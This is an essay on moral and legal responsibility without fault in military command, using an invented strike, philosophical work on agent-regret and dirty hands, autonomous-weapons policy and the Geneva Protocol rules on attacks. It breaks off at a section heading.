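# Responsibility Without Fault in Military Command, and What It Means for Oversight of Autonomous Weapons

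## What a commander can be responsible for

A military commander can be responsible in several ways for what her unit does, above all for the people it kills. She may have caused a death, had a duty to prevent it, deserve blame or punishment for it, owe someone an explanation, or feel that she must answer for it. Public argument about war tends to treat these as the same thing, because the cases that draw attention are crimes and blunders, where most of them apply at once. When a commander decides lawfully and carefully and civilians die anyway, some kinds of responsibility apply and others do not.

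Diplomats now discuss the distinction because of weapons that select their own targets. In UN talks in 2019, governments agreed that people must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons, reasoning that accountability cannot pass to a machine. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022), three researchers at a Stockholm peace institute, pointed out in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that governments had paid much less attention to how people would keep that responsibility in practice.

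An invented case, the cellar strike, helps separate the senses of "responsible". A commander must decide whether to attack an enemy command post in a house. Her staff watch the house for six hours and expect the attack to kill at most two civilians. She approves it. Nine civilians die because a family entered the cellar after the last check. The precautions are assumed to be reasonable: the staff watched for long enough, the last check came as late as anyone could fairly ask, and two expected deaths were not excessive for a target of that value (a comparison lawyers call proportionality).

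### Six senses of the word

The commander is causally responsible for the nine deaths because they would not have happened without her approval. So are the crew that released the weapon and, in a weaker sense, whoever put a command post in a house with a cellar. Talbert and Wolfendale note in *Drone Warfare, Civilian Deaths, and the Narrative of Honest Mistakes* that people cause many outcomes without being morally responsible for them. But causation does distinguish the commander from an officer in the next district who only reads about the strike. Bernard Williams's idea of agent-regret, the regret people have about harm they themselves caused, starts from that difference.

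Her role also gives her responsibilities, in the sense that a captain is responsible for her ship and crew, to use Talbert and Wolfendale's example. A captain has that responsibility even when nothing has gone wrong. Bo and colleagues make the same distinction in legal terms, between a forward-looking view (what people must do) and a backward-looking one (who answers for what they did). Before the strike, the commander had to verify the target, look for civilians and call off the attack if circumstances changed. By stipulation, she did all of this. After the strike, she still has duties, such as reporting the deaths and finding out what the surveillance missed.

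To be morally culpable is to be at fault and so deserve blame. Talbert and Wolfendale tie culpability to what a person's conduct expresses about her regard for other people. Ignorance is therefore not always an excuse, since a person may miss a danger because she cared too little to look, which is roughly what negligence means. Nothing in the cellar strike suggests that the commander was negligent. But if a drone had been overhead and free for a second look, and she had not asked for one because her shift was ending, she would deserve blame, even though the same nine people would have died and she would have been just as ignorant of the family.

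Legal culpability is fault that warrants punishment under a particular rule, and it does not always coincide with moral culpability. An officer may follow every rule and still be careless of strangers' lives, and another may disobey a lawful order for decent reasons and face a court martial. Command responsibility, the doctrine that makes commanders criminally liable for subordinates' crimes they should have prevented or punished, does not apply to the cellar strike because no subordinate committed a crime.

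That leaves accountability, the duty to explain a decision to someone entitled to judge it and to accept consequences. The commander has this duty even though she is not at fault. One reason is that readers know her precautions were reasonable only because the case stipulates it. Her superiors, an investigator and the surviving relatives can find out whether they were reasonable only if she discloses what the surveillance showed, how her staff arrived at the figure of two, when the last check took place and why she did not wait longer.

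That is probably not the whole reason, because the duty seems to continue even after an inquiry clears her. The relatives still have a claim to know why their family died, and the next commander needs to know how a family could get into a watched house unseen. The consequences she must accept can be ones that carry no blame, such as a rule that staff look again within minutes of release, or the loss of her authority to approve attacks on houses until the new procedure works.

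These later debts belong partly to the army or the state, which can apologise and pay compensation when she cannot do either on its behalf. But she made the judgement, so it falls to her to give the reasons for it. International law offers a loose parallel. Bo and colleagues explain that the general rules on state responsibility do not require the official who acted to have been at fault, unless the obligation in question does. Those rules do require a breach of some obligation, however, and the cellar strike involved none. The parallel shows that lawyers are familiar with answering without fault, but not that the law already demands it here.

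Finally, felt responsibility is a person's own sense that an outcome is theirs to answer for. A person can feel it before anyone has examined the facts. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, describes a firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan in August 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, his machine-gun team confirmed it, and he authorised them to engage. They fired on the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. He remembers immediately telling his commander, without waiting to learn whether he was at fault, that it was "my decision and my responsibility". The parallel with the cellar strike is limited because the casualties were fellow soldiers who survived. His remark that he "got it wrong" could also mean either that he was at fault or that he reached a false conclusion from good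 evidence.

### Where fault and feeling part

Crossing fault with feeling gives four positions.

| | Feels responsible | Does not feel responsible |
|---|---|---|
| **At fault** | A commander skips the last check to save time, nine people die, and she reports the omission herself. | A commander skips the last check, nine people die, and he puts it down to the fortunes of war. |
| **Not at fault** | The commander in the cellar strike goes on regarding the nine deaths as hers to answer for after an inquiry clears her. | The same commander accepts the inquiry's finding and thinks of the deaths as bad luck. |

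The table simplifies, since fault and feelings of responsibility both come in degrees and people can feel responsible for a share of something. It is still a useful reminder that whether people feel responsible is poor evidence of whether they are at fault, although one is often inferred from the other.

People can make two opposite mistakes about a blameless commander who feels responsible. They may treat her words as a confession, in which case the army punishes the officers most willing to speak up and teaches the rest to keep quiet. Or they may tell her that she has no reason to feel responsible because she did nothing wrong, which assumes that such a feeling can only be a response to fault. That assumption may be true, but it needs an argument. Her feeling may also be useful, because an officer who regards the deaths as her responsibility has a motive to ask how the family got in.

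When a commander is at fault but doesn't feel at fault, other people suffer for it. Nobody apologises or changes the procedure, so the next family runs the same risk. Talbert and Wolfendale think that official language encourages this. On 29 August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten Afghan civilians, seven of them children, and a Pentagon investigation described it as an "honest mistake". They argue that this description makes regret seem appropriate, but guilt or shame out of place. The label doesn't show what the officers privately felt, so Kabul is only a possible example for this cell of the table. But official language could plausibly have this effect even when nobody is lying.

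Talbert and Wolfendale would also question the stipulation in the cellar strike. They hold that few if any of the civilian deaths from US drone strikes were excusable as honest mistakes, because practices inside the military distorted what people knew and because the killings often reflected a relative disregard for civilians. They cite Neta Crawford's observation that civilian deaths rose and fell as US rules of engagement and procedures changed, which would be odd if the deaths were unavoidable. This is a serious reason for distrust when an army calls its own conduct "reasonable". But it bears much more on how often commanders are blameless than on whether a blameless commander still has something to answer for.

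### Who authorises and who executes

The person who approves an attack and the person who releases the weapon are usually different people, and others are also involved. *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US military's main policy on weapons with autonomous functions, requires appropriate care of everyone who authorises, directs or operates them. Bo and colleagues likewise use "user" for whoever plans, decides on or carries out an attack, whether one person or a group.

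The chain in the cellar strike might run like this. A higher headquarters has delegated to the commander the authority to approve attacks of this size. Analysts watch the video and report who enters and leaves the house. A planner chooses the weapon and estimates how many people it will kill, and a legal adviser gives an opinion, which the commander is free to reject. She approves the attack and an aircrew carries it out, though they can hold fire if they see something that she did not. Orders sent down this chain and information sent up it can both get lost.

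The crew caused the deaths most directly but had the least say over whether to attack, while the commander had the most say but may have seen the house only on a screen. Each knew only part of the facts. Talbert and Wolfendale describe a drone strike as a collective action by many people with specific and partial knowledge, and warn that if investigators ask each person in turn whether they knew civilians would die, moral responsibility "disappears from the picture". In a variant of the case, one analyst had learned that neighbours used the cellar as a shelter, but the planner had not. The unit held the information that would have saved the family, though perhaps no member was careless. This is one reason armies want a named person to approve a strike. She can't know everything her staff know, but somebody has to put together what they do know, and she can be asked how she did it.

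### Weapons that select targets and software that proposes them

An autonomous weapon system changes what that named person decides. The Department of Defense defines such a system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as guardian of the laws of war, gives nearly the same definition in its *Frequently asked questions*. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors detect signals such as heat, shape, speed or a radar signature, and its software compares them with a stored "target profile", a general description of the kind of thing to attack. A match triggers the attack. This process doesn't require artificial intelligence, and air-defence systems generally run on simple rule-based software. The ICRC counts the anti-missile defences on warships as autonomous weapons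 already in use.

A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets or actions while a person formally decides. It can be far more sophisticated than a ship's missile defence without being an autonomous weapon, because a person decides whether its output leads to an attack.

The cellar strike could be carried out with either a decision-support system or an autonomous weapon. In the first case, software sifts the video and intercepted signals, marks the house as a probable command post and estimates that an attack would kill two people. The commander reads this and approves an attack on that house. In the second case, she approves a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds something to hit, with a target profile based on the radio emissions of a command post. It strikes the house an hour later. She has decided on an area, a period and a type of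 target, but has never considered this house or its cellar. Bo and colleagues note that people who configure and deploy such weapons will not necessarily know the exact targets, location, timing or circumstances of the force that results. This limited knowledge gives rise to the worry about a "responsibility gap", in which a machine causes harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible.

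The distinction depends on who formally decides, however little thought they give it. A commander who approves each proposal at a glance is therefore still using a decision-support system. The ICRC warns that automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a machine's output, especially under time pressure, may lead people to approve its recommendations without scrutiny.

Writers on the subject often describe the human position by reference to a "loop" of decisions:

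- A person is in the loop when the weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected or approved.
- A person is on the loop when the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while a person supervises and can stop it.
- A person is out of the loop when the weapon selects and attacks targets with nobody supervising who could step in.

These are working terms, not universally agreed legal classifications, as Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) cautions. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the think tank CSIS, pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" had never appeared in Pentagon policy, and the 2023 directive doesn't use it either. The Pentagon's own categories correspond only roughly to these terms. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* matches "in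 the loop" with semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" with operator-supervised autonomous weapons. Under the directive, a weapon in the second category is still autonomous even though a supervisor can override it.

Whether a weapon is autonomous can also depend on how a force chooses to use it. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone that the American company Anduril has marketed as having an operator "on the loop". According to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, however, an operator in the field makes the final decision on each target, which puts that person in the loop.

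The harder question is how specific the human choice has to be. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but a general class, such as one model of tank, does not qualify. Just Security describes a hypothetical swarm of drones sent against a formation that has scattered by the time they arrive. If the drones hunt down individual tanks across the area, it is unclear whether they are still carrying out the operator's choice. A real strike raises a similar doubt about whether the operators chose the target. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. According to a New York Times investigation relayed by Outlook India, operators directed the drone towards the station and its software then selected the object to hit, apparently propane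 tanks.

Diplomats have been working on the same boundary. *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft by the UN's expert group, the GGE on LAWS, described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention in those steps. At the group's September 2026 session, the Chair explained that a system that itself picks targets within a given class still fits the description (United Nations transcript). The group adopted its report on 4 September, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The report affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, but Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), complains that states cut its references to predictability and traceability,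 qualities an investigator would need to reconstruct an attack. Anews reports that a review conference in November gave the experts two more years and left open whether any resulting rules will be binding.

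## Philosophical arguments for responsibility without fault

Suppose an inquiry clears the commander in the cellar strike, but she still feels she must answer for the nine deaths. She may be right, or her feeling may be like fear that lasts after the danger has gone, real but not evidence that she is responsible. Philosophers have argued about this since the 1970s, mostly using road accidents as examples. These are easier to think about than a strike because nobody meant to hurt anyone, but that also limits what they can show about war.

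### The lorry driver

Bernard Williams introduced agent-regret in his essay "Moral Luck", which the website Information Philosopher reproduces. In his example, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Williams expected the driver to feel differently from any spectator, even one sitting next to him in the cab. Both are sorry that the child died, but the driver also thinks that he might have acted otherwise, and he may look for some way to make it up to the family. Friends will try to talk him out of the feeling, and Williams thought they were right to try, but that they would have doubts about a driver who agreed too readily.

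Williams proposed a test to distinguish agent-regret from a mere willingness to pay for damage. In the test, the driver learns that an insurer has compensated the victim out of premiums that somebody else paid. If this settles his unease, he was only worried about who should bear the cost. If he is still uneasy, he regards the harm as something he did, and he may want to do something about it himself even where nothing could count as compensation. By the same test, a commander does not have agent-regret if a payment from the army's claims office is enough to put the nine deaths out of her mind.

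Williams also held that it would be "a kind of insanity" never to have such feelings, and that any idea of rationality that excluded them was itself insane. This goes further than the psychological claim, which a sceptic can accept. His reason was that people cannot separate what they have done from what resulted from it. Anyone's history as an agent mixes things she willed with things she did not. She can conclude that responsibility is a fairly superficial idea, or she can take it seriously and accept that some of what she is responsible for came about by luck. Luck played a part both in destroying the command post and in what happened to the family in the cellar, so a commander who counts the first among her achievements cannot easily say that the second had nothing to do with her.

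The commander can feel agent-regret without thinking that she decided badly. Williams described people who deliberate well, are sorry about the result, and still stand by the way they decided. The commander can wish she had never approved the strike and also believe that she should approve the next one if the evidence is equally good.

### Judging people only for what they control

Thomas Nagel, an American philosopher, answered Williams in an essay with the same title, which McCracken and Stanley reprint in *Responsibility and Moral Luck*. He started from what philosophers call the control principle, that we should judge people morally only for what is within their control. This principle explains why we excuse someone who was pushed or who could not have known the circumstances. But luck affects how actions turn out, what situations people face, what temperament they have and what caused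 them to act as they did. If we applied the principle consistently, we could judge people for almost nothing. In practice we still judge them for things that depended partly on luck, which Nagel called moral luck.

Nagel wrote that a driver who kills a child through no fault of his own will feel terrible but will not have to reproach himself, so he did not count this case as moral luck. His example of moral luck is a driver who neglected to have his brakes checked. This driver will blame himself for the death if a child runs out and dies, but only slightly for his negligence if no child runs out. Yet he was equally negligent in both cases and had no control over whether a child ran out.

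This appears to clear the blameless commander of responsibility as well, but Nagel's other examples are closer to her situation. In 1825 the Decembrists, a group of Russian officers, persuaded their troops to revolt against the tsar. The revolt failed and the soldiers suffered terrible punishments. Nagel held that the officers bore some responsibility for those punishments, although they would have been heroes if they had succeeded. He denied that someone deciding under uncertainty can always choose an option that leaves her beyond reproach whatever happens. A commander who approves a strike based on an estimate is also deciding under uncertainty, and other people's lives are at stake.

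Nagel was not comfortable with this conclusion either. Judging a decision by the probabilities at the time, and ignoring what happened afterwards, also seemed rational to him. Holding people to account for every result would be like strict liability, the legal rule that makes someone liable without fault, which he thought irrational as a moral position. He did not resolve the conflict. The control principle still seems the better guide to blame. An army that blamed officers for results alone would condemn unlucky officers and promote careless ones whose strikes happened to kill nobody. But the principle is about judging people, and a person can owe something to others without deserving blame.

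### Owning the effects

Wolf (2001), in *The Moral of Moral Luck*, tries to keep both intuitions. She imagines two truck drivers who have neglected their brakes to the same degree, each raising the risk of an accident by ten per cent. One kills a child and the other gets home safely. Wolf thinks they deserve equal blame, and that people tend to blame the first driver more for some unflattering reasons. We rarely hear about carelessness that does no harm, and when harm occurs, we suspect carelessness and want someone to be angry with.

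She then considered how the drivers react. The first has nightmares, cannot drive for weeks and wants to do something for the child's family. The second reads about the accident in the paper, gets his brakes repaired and drives on without difficulty. Neither reaction seems odd, but we would be appalled if the first driver had reacted like the second, and we would worry about the second driver's mental balance if he had reacted like the first. The drivers are equally at fault, so fault cannot explain why we expect them to react differently.

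Wolf explains this with a virtue that has no name in English. People with this virtue take responsibility for their actions and the consequences, and they are generous about what counts as "what I did" when that means accepting a burden. Such a person offers to pay for a vase she broke even if it is unclear whether she was at fault. Similarly, the head of an agency may take the blame for harm that its practices caused. Wolf says that taking more responsibility is not always better, since a person can take too much, just as she can be too generous with money.

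Wolf considers this a virtue partly because it resembles generosity. But generosity doesn't explain why we expect the person who broke the vase to offer to pay, since the same offer from a bystander would also be generous and we would find it puzzling. So Wolf adds that people affect one another by accident all the time, and that someone who treats only her intentions as truly hers cuts herself off from the people she affects. This second reason seems more important for a commander. An officer two districts away could write the relatives a kind letter, but it would not replace one from the commander.

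Both drivers in Wolf's main example were negligent, so her argument needs another step to apply to a commander who was not. Wolf briefly adds that the effects of an action also matter to how a "nonfaulty" agent should regard herself, and that such an agent may appropriately feel agent-regret but not guilt. On this view, the commander is right to tell the relatives that she gave the order and to stay and answer their questions, but she would be mistaken to think herself guilty.

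Sussman (2014), in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?*, thinks Wolf leaves too much unexplained. If the virtue consists in accepting that our actions have effects beyond our control, it is unclear why the virtue should concern harm we cause more than harm we fail to prevent, or why it should not also apply to good effects. He imagines a cyclist who accidentally knocks a child out of the path of a truck and is badly hurt. The cyclist can be glad that he saved the child, but it is doubtful that the parents owe him the gratitude they would owe a deliberate rescuer. Wolf herself left the question of good effects open.

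In *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency* (2011), David Enoch approaches the problem through duties instead of character. He distinguishes being responsible, which is a fact about what has already happened, from taking responsibility, which is something a person does. In its strong sense, taking responsibility makes someone responsible for something she was not responsible for before. This has limits, since nobody alive today can take responsibility for Thomas Jefferson's ownership of slaves. A person also does not need to take responsibility for her own actions, because she is already responsible for them. Between these extremes are things like the acts of her country, the acts of her young children and the consequences of her actions that she could not control. Enoch calls this area "penumbral agency" and holds that people sometimes have a moral duty to take responsibility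 for what falls within it.

If Enoch is right, agent-regret can be appropriate without any moral luck. The driver has acquired a duty by hitting the child, but he is not a worse person for it. Duties often depend on luck, and this is not paradoxical. For example, a strong swimmer who happens to be on the beach when a child gets into difficulty has a duty that an equally strong swimmer at home does not.

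The penumbra is useful for thinking about command because an officer's penumbra includes what her subordinates do. In *Conscientious Centaurs*, Alexander (2025), a US Navy officer, describes an infantry commander who feels a moral burden for what her Marines choose to do once they have deployed and she can no longer control them. Sussman objects that Enoch gets the driver's experience wrong by leaving out self-reproach, and that taking responsibility for one's country seems closer to shame, or to guaranteeing someone else's debt. That may be a fair criticism of Enoch's account of an emotion, but it matters less for the relatives, who need the commander to answer them whether or not she reproaches herself.

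### Why the driver apologises

Most people think the driver should ask the parents for forgiveness, and that the parents, once they are able to, should tell him there is nothing to forgive. Yet Sussman points out that something would be badly wrong with a driver who foresaw this answer and therefore didn't ask.

Sussman explains this by looking at the moments before the accident. The driver is then what philosophers call an innocent threat. He has done nothing wrong, but the child would be entitled to stop him by force if she could. A bystander could also ram the truck to save her, and the driver could defend himself against either of them. Bad luck has made blameless people enemies, and once the danger is over they need a way to acknowledge together that they were enemies and no longer are. There is no ritual for this, so they borrow the one for wrongdoing. By apologising, the driver accepts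 that the parents may for a time treat him much as they would treat someone who had wronged them, and that he has no grounds to complain. When they tell him that he needs no forgiveness, they give up that entitlement.

So the driver may have to insist on his guilt for a while, even though other people should not hold him guilty. Sussman denies that this is play-acting and compares it to offering to pay when his much richer father takes him to an expensive restaurant. He knows his father will and should refuse, but he would pay if his father accepted. If the parents never release the driver, he may eventually release himself, once there is no realistic hope of an answer.

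This account also explains the cyclist. Someone who accidentally does me good has never been my enemy, so we have nothing to settle.

A missile aimed at a house is, if anything, a clearer threat than a truck. But Sussman's ritual requires two parties and an end to the hostilities, and a commander may have neither. She may be fighting in the same district the next morning. The relatives may be in enemy territory, or may regard the war as a crime and want nothing from her. She still has a reason to make the offer, but she is much less likely than the driver to get an answer that would release her.

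### Three ways for civilians to die

The lorry driver did not intend to hit anyone and did not expect to. Commanders usually intend to kill somebody, and they often know that others will die too. Arguments about their responsibility tend to run together three different cases:

- **An accident.** A bomb's guidance fails and it hits a farm that nobody expected to be in danger.
- **Accepted deaths.** A commander knows that a caretaker and his wife live beside an ammunition depot. She judges that two deaths would be proportionate and attacks, and the couple die as her staff predicted.
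- **Dirty hands.** A commander promises an informer that her soldiers will guard his family. She then needs those soldiers to stop a massacre in the next valley and sends them there, and the enemy kills the family.

Nobody foresaw that the family would be in the cellar, but the commander, unlike the lorry driver, had accepted that civilians might die. The strike therefore falls between an accident and a case in which the deaths were accepted in advance.

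The arguments so far concern accidents, and they apply to the farm with little change. They fit accepted deaths less well, because the commander knew what would happen to the caretaker and his wife and chose it. *Political Action* (Walzer, 1973) describes an old Christian answer, St Augustine's soldier, who understands that killing is terrible even in a just war but is sad about it, not guilty. Later Christian writers on just war developed the doctrine of double effect, which permits some harms that a person foresees but does not intend, provided that they are proportionate. This doctrine covers whether the commander may attack, but not what she owes the couple's children afterwards.

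Williams argued that the rest of us can rightly approve of a political decision while the people it injured rightly complain about it. He thought it would be patronising to tell them that they are too closely involved to judge the decision as a whole, and that nobody can demand that they accept the justification. If the same is true of deaths that a commander accepts, the commander's proportionality assessment may be correct and the caretaker's children may still be entitled to reject it.

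The commander can be answerable to them even if she has not wronged them. Sussman imagines a doctor who rightly neglects one patient to treat several others. The doctor may owe him an explanation of why she put the others first and some assurance that she gave his interests equal weight. She may also owe it to him to listen without taking offence at his anger. She can do all of this without expressing contrition. The commander's duty to explain is surely stronger, since she killed two people, while the doctor failed to help one.

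Some philosophers would go further and say that the couple were wronged, because the commander overrode their right to life, which they had done nothing to lose. On this view, most proportionate attacks that kill civilians are cases of dirty hands.

### Dirty hands and the bombing of German cities

Michael Walzer, an American political theorist, took the phrase "dirty hands" from a play by Sartre. In his best-known example, a politician who has often and angrily condemned torture wins office on a promise to end a colonial war. Terrorists have hidden bombs in apartment buildings around the colonial capital, and a captured rebel leader probably knows where they are. The politician orders his men to torture the prisoner. Walzer holds that this was right in utilitarian terms, which judge an act by its consequences, but that the politician is still guilty of a moral crime. In Walzer's view, sadness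 like that of Augustine's soldier is not enough. The politician must believe he is guilty, and his willingness to bear that guilt is the only evidence he can give that he is a moral man.

Luck plays little part in this example. The politician knows exactly what he is doing, so the control principle doesn't excuse him. Walzer's argument instead requires that some acts remain wrong even when circumstances require them, and he concedes that there is no dilemma otherwise. Utilitarians deny that such acts exist. In their view, the politician made a hard decision correctly, and perhaps people should honour him for it. The example also fits lawful command poorly, because international law prohibits torture in all circumstances. The case of the broken promise to the informer has the same structure as Walzer's problem without the illegality. The commander was right to send her soldiers to stop the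 massacre, but she also betrayed a man who had trusted her.

Nick and de Wijze observe that everyone writing on dirty hands over the past fifty years has had to engage with Walzer's article. Stephen de Wijze, a political philosopher at Manchester, has argued elsewhere that neither of the familiar emotions, agent-regret and ordinary remorse, fits these cases. Agent-regret is too weak, since the driver in a pure accident can feel it without having betrayed anyone, and a person who feels ordinary remorse thinks she should have acted differently. De Wijze proposes "tragic remorse", the anguish of someone who did what she had to do and in doing so committed a real wrong that leaves a moral stain. This describes the commander who broke her promise quite well, but it would be the wrong emotion for the commander whose bomb hit the farm.

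Walzer later discussed a real commander in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), in a section called "The Dishonoring of Arthur Harris". Harris led the Royal Air Force's bombing of German cities from 1942. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* notes that Walzer was using the idea of dirty hands, without the name, when he wrote about "supreme emergency", a threat so grave that it might override the ordinary rules of war. According to The Past's *War Classics*, Walzer held that Britain could no longer justify the mass killing of German civilians once Germany was clearly heading for defeat, and that the postwar ostracism of Harris and his crews reflected Churchill's belated recognition of this. Walzer granted that Harris had a legitimate complaint, since he had done what his government wanted and Churchill deserved a full share of any blame. But he thought there was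 moral value in a nation declining to celebrate what it had done.

Harris's treatment seems a poor model for acknowledging dirty hands. If Walzer is right about the dates, some of the bombing was a justified wrong and some was simply wrong, and withholding honours does not distinguish between them. It also left Harris, and crews who had obeyed orders, with a disgrace that belonged largely to the people who set the policy. Lee, writing in the RAF's journal *Air Power Review*, considers Harris a scapegoat who publicly bore the moral blame for others who were more responsible.

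### Guilt, doubt and the conscientious officer

The simplest objection to these arguments is that guilt without fault is irrational. Feeling guilty partly consists in believing that one has done wrong, so a commander who feels guilty but believes she did nothing wrong is contradicting herself. This seems correct about guilt, and Wolf agrees that guilt is inappropriate for someone who has done nothing wrong. But neither Enoch's duty to take responsibility nor the explanation that Sussman's doctor gives her patient involves a belief in one's own fault. A commander who believes she did nothing wrong can therefore consistently say "I owe their family an answer", though not "I murdered them". The objection doesn't fit Walzer's politician, because Walzer thinks that he did do wrong. In that case, a sceptic would dispute the idea that an act can be both right and wrong.

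A subtler sceptic says that agent-regret only tracks doubt about whether one was careful. Sussman develops this account at length, though he argues that it is incomplete. The driver may believe that he was attentive, but people are biased in their own favour, and a decent person will take seriously the possibility that he was at fault until somebody less biased clears him. He also has reason to err towards apologising, because an unnecessary apology is usually a kindness and withholding one that is due is an injustice. This account explains why we expect agent-regret immediately after an accident and are glad when it fades as the facts emerge. It is also highly plausible for commanders, because the standard for adequate surveillance is often vague and much of the evidence comes from their own staff.

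If this explanation were complete, nothing would remain once an inquiry had cleared the commander. Williams would reply that his driver is faultless by stipulation, and that we would still find it strange if the driver felt no more than a spectator would. The sceptic can answer that our intuitions come from real accidents, in which some doubt nearly always remains, and that stipulating faultlessness doesn't remove those intuitions. Neither argument settles the matter, and Sussman himself thinks the case for agent-regret is less decisive than Williams supposed. The position of the relatives favours Williams, at least slightly. They may fully accept that nobody was careless and still want to hear from the person who gave the order, and this wish doesn't depend on any doubts she has about herself.

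The practical difference is also fairly small. A commander who doubts that she was careful enough has good reason to disclose what she knew and let someone else judge whether she was, which is most of what accountability requires of her.

Sussman considers another way to explain the feeling away. Someone who chooses a risky activity and benefits when it goes well should, in fairness, bear the loss when it goes badly. This is a good argument for compensation, but an insurance scheme, or a state fund in war, would satisfy it. The argument doesn't explain why the driver should go and see the parents himself.

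A more practical worry is that praising felt responsibility burdens the conscientious. If an army commends officers who take responsibility for the deaths they caused, those who already lie awake over the deaths will take on the most, and the indifferent will take on none. Superiors may also find it convenient when a commander takes responsibility, since nobody then asks who decided how many drones she would have for surveillance. Lee's reading of Harris shows that the worry is realistic.

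Williams accepted that agent-regret can become irrational and self-punishing. Wolf thinks that friends should remind the unlucky driver how limited his fault was, and Sussman lets him exonerate himself in the end. These remedies are for individuals. An institution does better to attach the duties to the position than to agent-regret, so that every commander whose strike kills civilians has to explain it, including one who is untroubled by the deaths. Enoch's account suits this arrangement because a person can carry out a duty to take responsibility without anguish. Conscientious officers will probably still suffer more than others, and clinical research would have to establish whether answering to someone protects them from moral injury.

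### What the commander owes

Explanation has the best support, because even the sceptics think the commander has reasons to offer it. If secrecy prevents her from telling the relatives everything, she can tell an investigator more, though to the relatives that is a poor substitute.

What she should apologise for depends on the case. After an accident, she can sincerely say she is sorry she did it without promising to act differently. Sussman thinks this is the main difference between the blameless driver's apology and a wrongdoer's. Apologising for accepted deaths is more difficult. If she would order the same attack tomorrow, she cannot sincerely tell the caretaker's children that she should not have ordered it. She can still acknowledge that their parents had a claim not to die and that she overrode it. She owes the informer an ordinary apology for a broken promise.

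Williams noted that an action can have reparative significance without compensating anyone, so repair can involve more than the state's money. The commander can make sure that officials do not neglect the relatives' claim, or help get an injured survivor to a hospital. Sometimes the commander can do nothing useful, and then, as Williams says, only the wish to make reparation remains.

These writers say less about remembrance, but it follows fairly naturally from Wolf's view that the child's death should become a significant part of the driver's own history. A commander might learn the names of the nine people and make sure the unit's record of the operation includes them. If the whole family died, or nobody can reach the survivors, remembrance may be the only one of these duties she can carry out.

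These arguments do not justify punishing a commander who was not at fault. Punishment expresses blame, and Wolf's principle that equal fault deserves equal blame implies that someone without fault deserves none. In Sussman's example, the parents should tell the driver that he needs no forgiveness, which would make little sense if he also deserved a prison sentence. Williams explicitly set punishment aside as a separate matter. If Enoch is right that there is a duty to take responsibility, a commander who refuses to explain herself may deserve blame for refusing, but her refusal does not make her blameworthy for the deaths.

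Walzer is the difficult case, because he wanted politicians with dirty hands to face some kind of punishment or penance. But he wanted this because he believed they were guilty of a moral crime. His argument gives no grounds for punishing the commander whose bomb hit the farm or the one who approved the cellar strike. It could apply to the commander who broke her promise to the informer, though even for her, penance seems more fitting than a court martial.

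## Where legal liability begins and ends

A commander may owe the relatives an explanation even if no court can hold her liable. Blowing up an occupied house is ordinarily murder. In a war between states, however, members of the armed forces have a right to fight, and nobody may prosecute them for lawful acts of war. Other people lack this protection. *“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) cites three men whom a Dutch court convicted of murder in 2022 for their part in shooting down the airliner MH17, although the crew that fired the missile probably mistook it for a military aircraft. The commander in the cellar strike has the right to fight, so her liability depends on whether she broke the rules on attacks and, if she did, on what she knew and intended.

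### The rules on attacks

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has never ratified it but accepts many of its rules on attacks as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

Article 48 requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 51 prohibits attacks on civilians and indiscriminate attacks, such as those not directed at a specific military objective or those using a weapon that cannot be directed at one. This principle of distinction concerns the target of an attack, and an attack may kill people who were not its target. The commander directed her attack at the house, which was a military objective because it contained a command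 post. The family in the cellar were still civilians, but their presence did not make the house a civilian object.

Their deaths matter under the principle of proportionality. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack "which may be expected to cause" civilian losses that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The test compares the losses and the advantage that the commander could foresee before the attack. She had to weigh two expected deaths against the military advantage she anticipated from destroying the post. The treaty sets no ratio of civilian deaths to military advantage, and reasonable officers could disagree about what is excessive. But unless she had reason to expect nine deaths, she did not have to consider whether nine would be excessive.

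On its own, this rule would reward a commander for not looking, since she could keep her estimate low by staying ignorant. Article 57, on precautions, prevents that. It requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to:

- do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective
- choose weapons and tactics that avoid civilian deaths, or at least minimise them
- refrain from an attack if they should expect excessive civilian losses, and call it off if that becomes apparent later
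- warn civilians effectively in advance, unless circumstances do not permit it.

Several states declared when they ratified the Protocol that "feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time, including the military circumstances. Six hours of surveillance may therefore be enough for some houses but not others. The commander could not warn the people in the house without also emptying the command post. The most important precaution in her case was the last check, which by stipulation was late enough. If the aircrew had seen the family go in while they could still divert the bomb, they would have had to divert it if nine deaths would have been excessive. They did not see the family, so no one broke a rule, even though nine people died.

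### Judging by what she could have known

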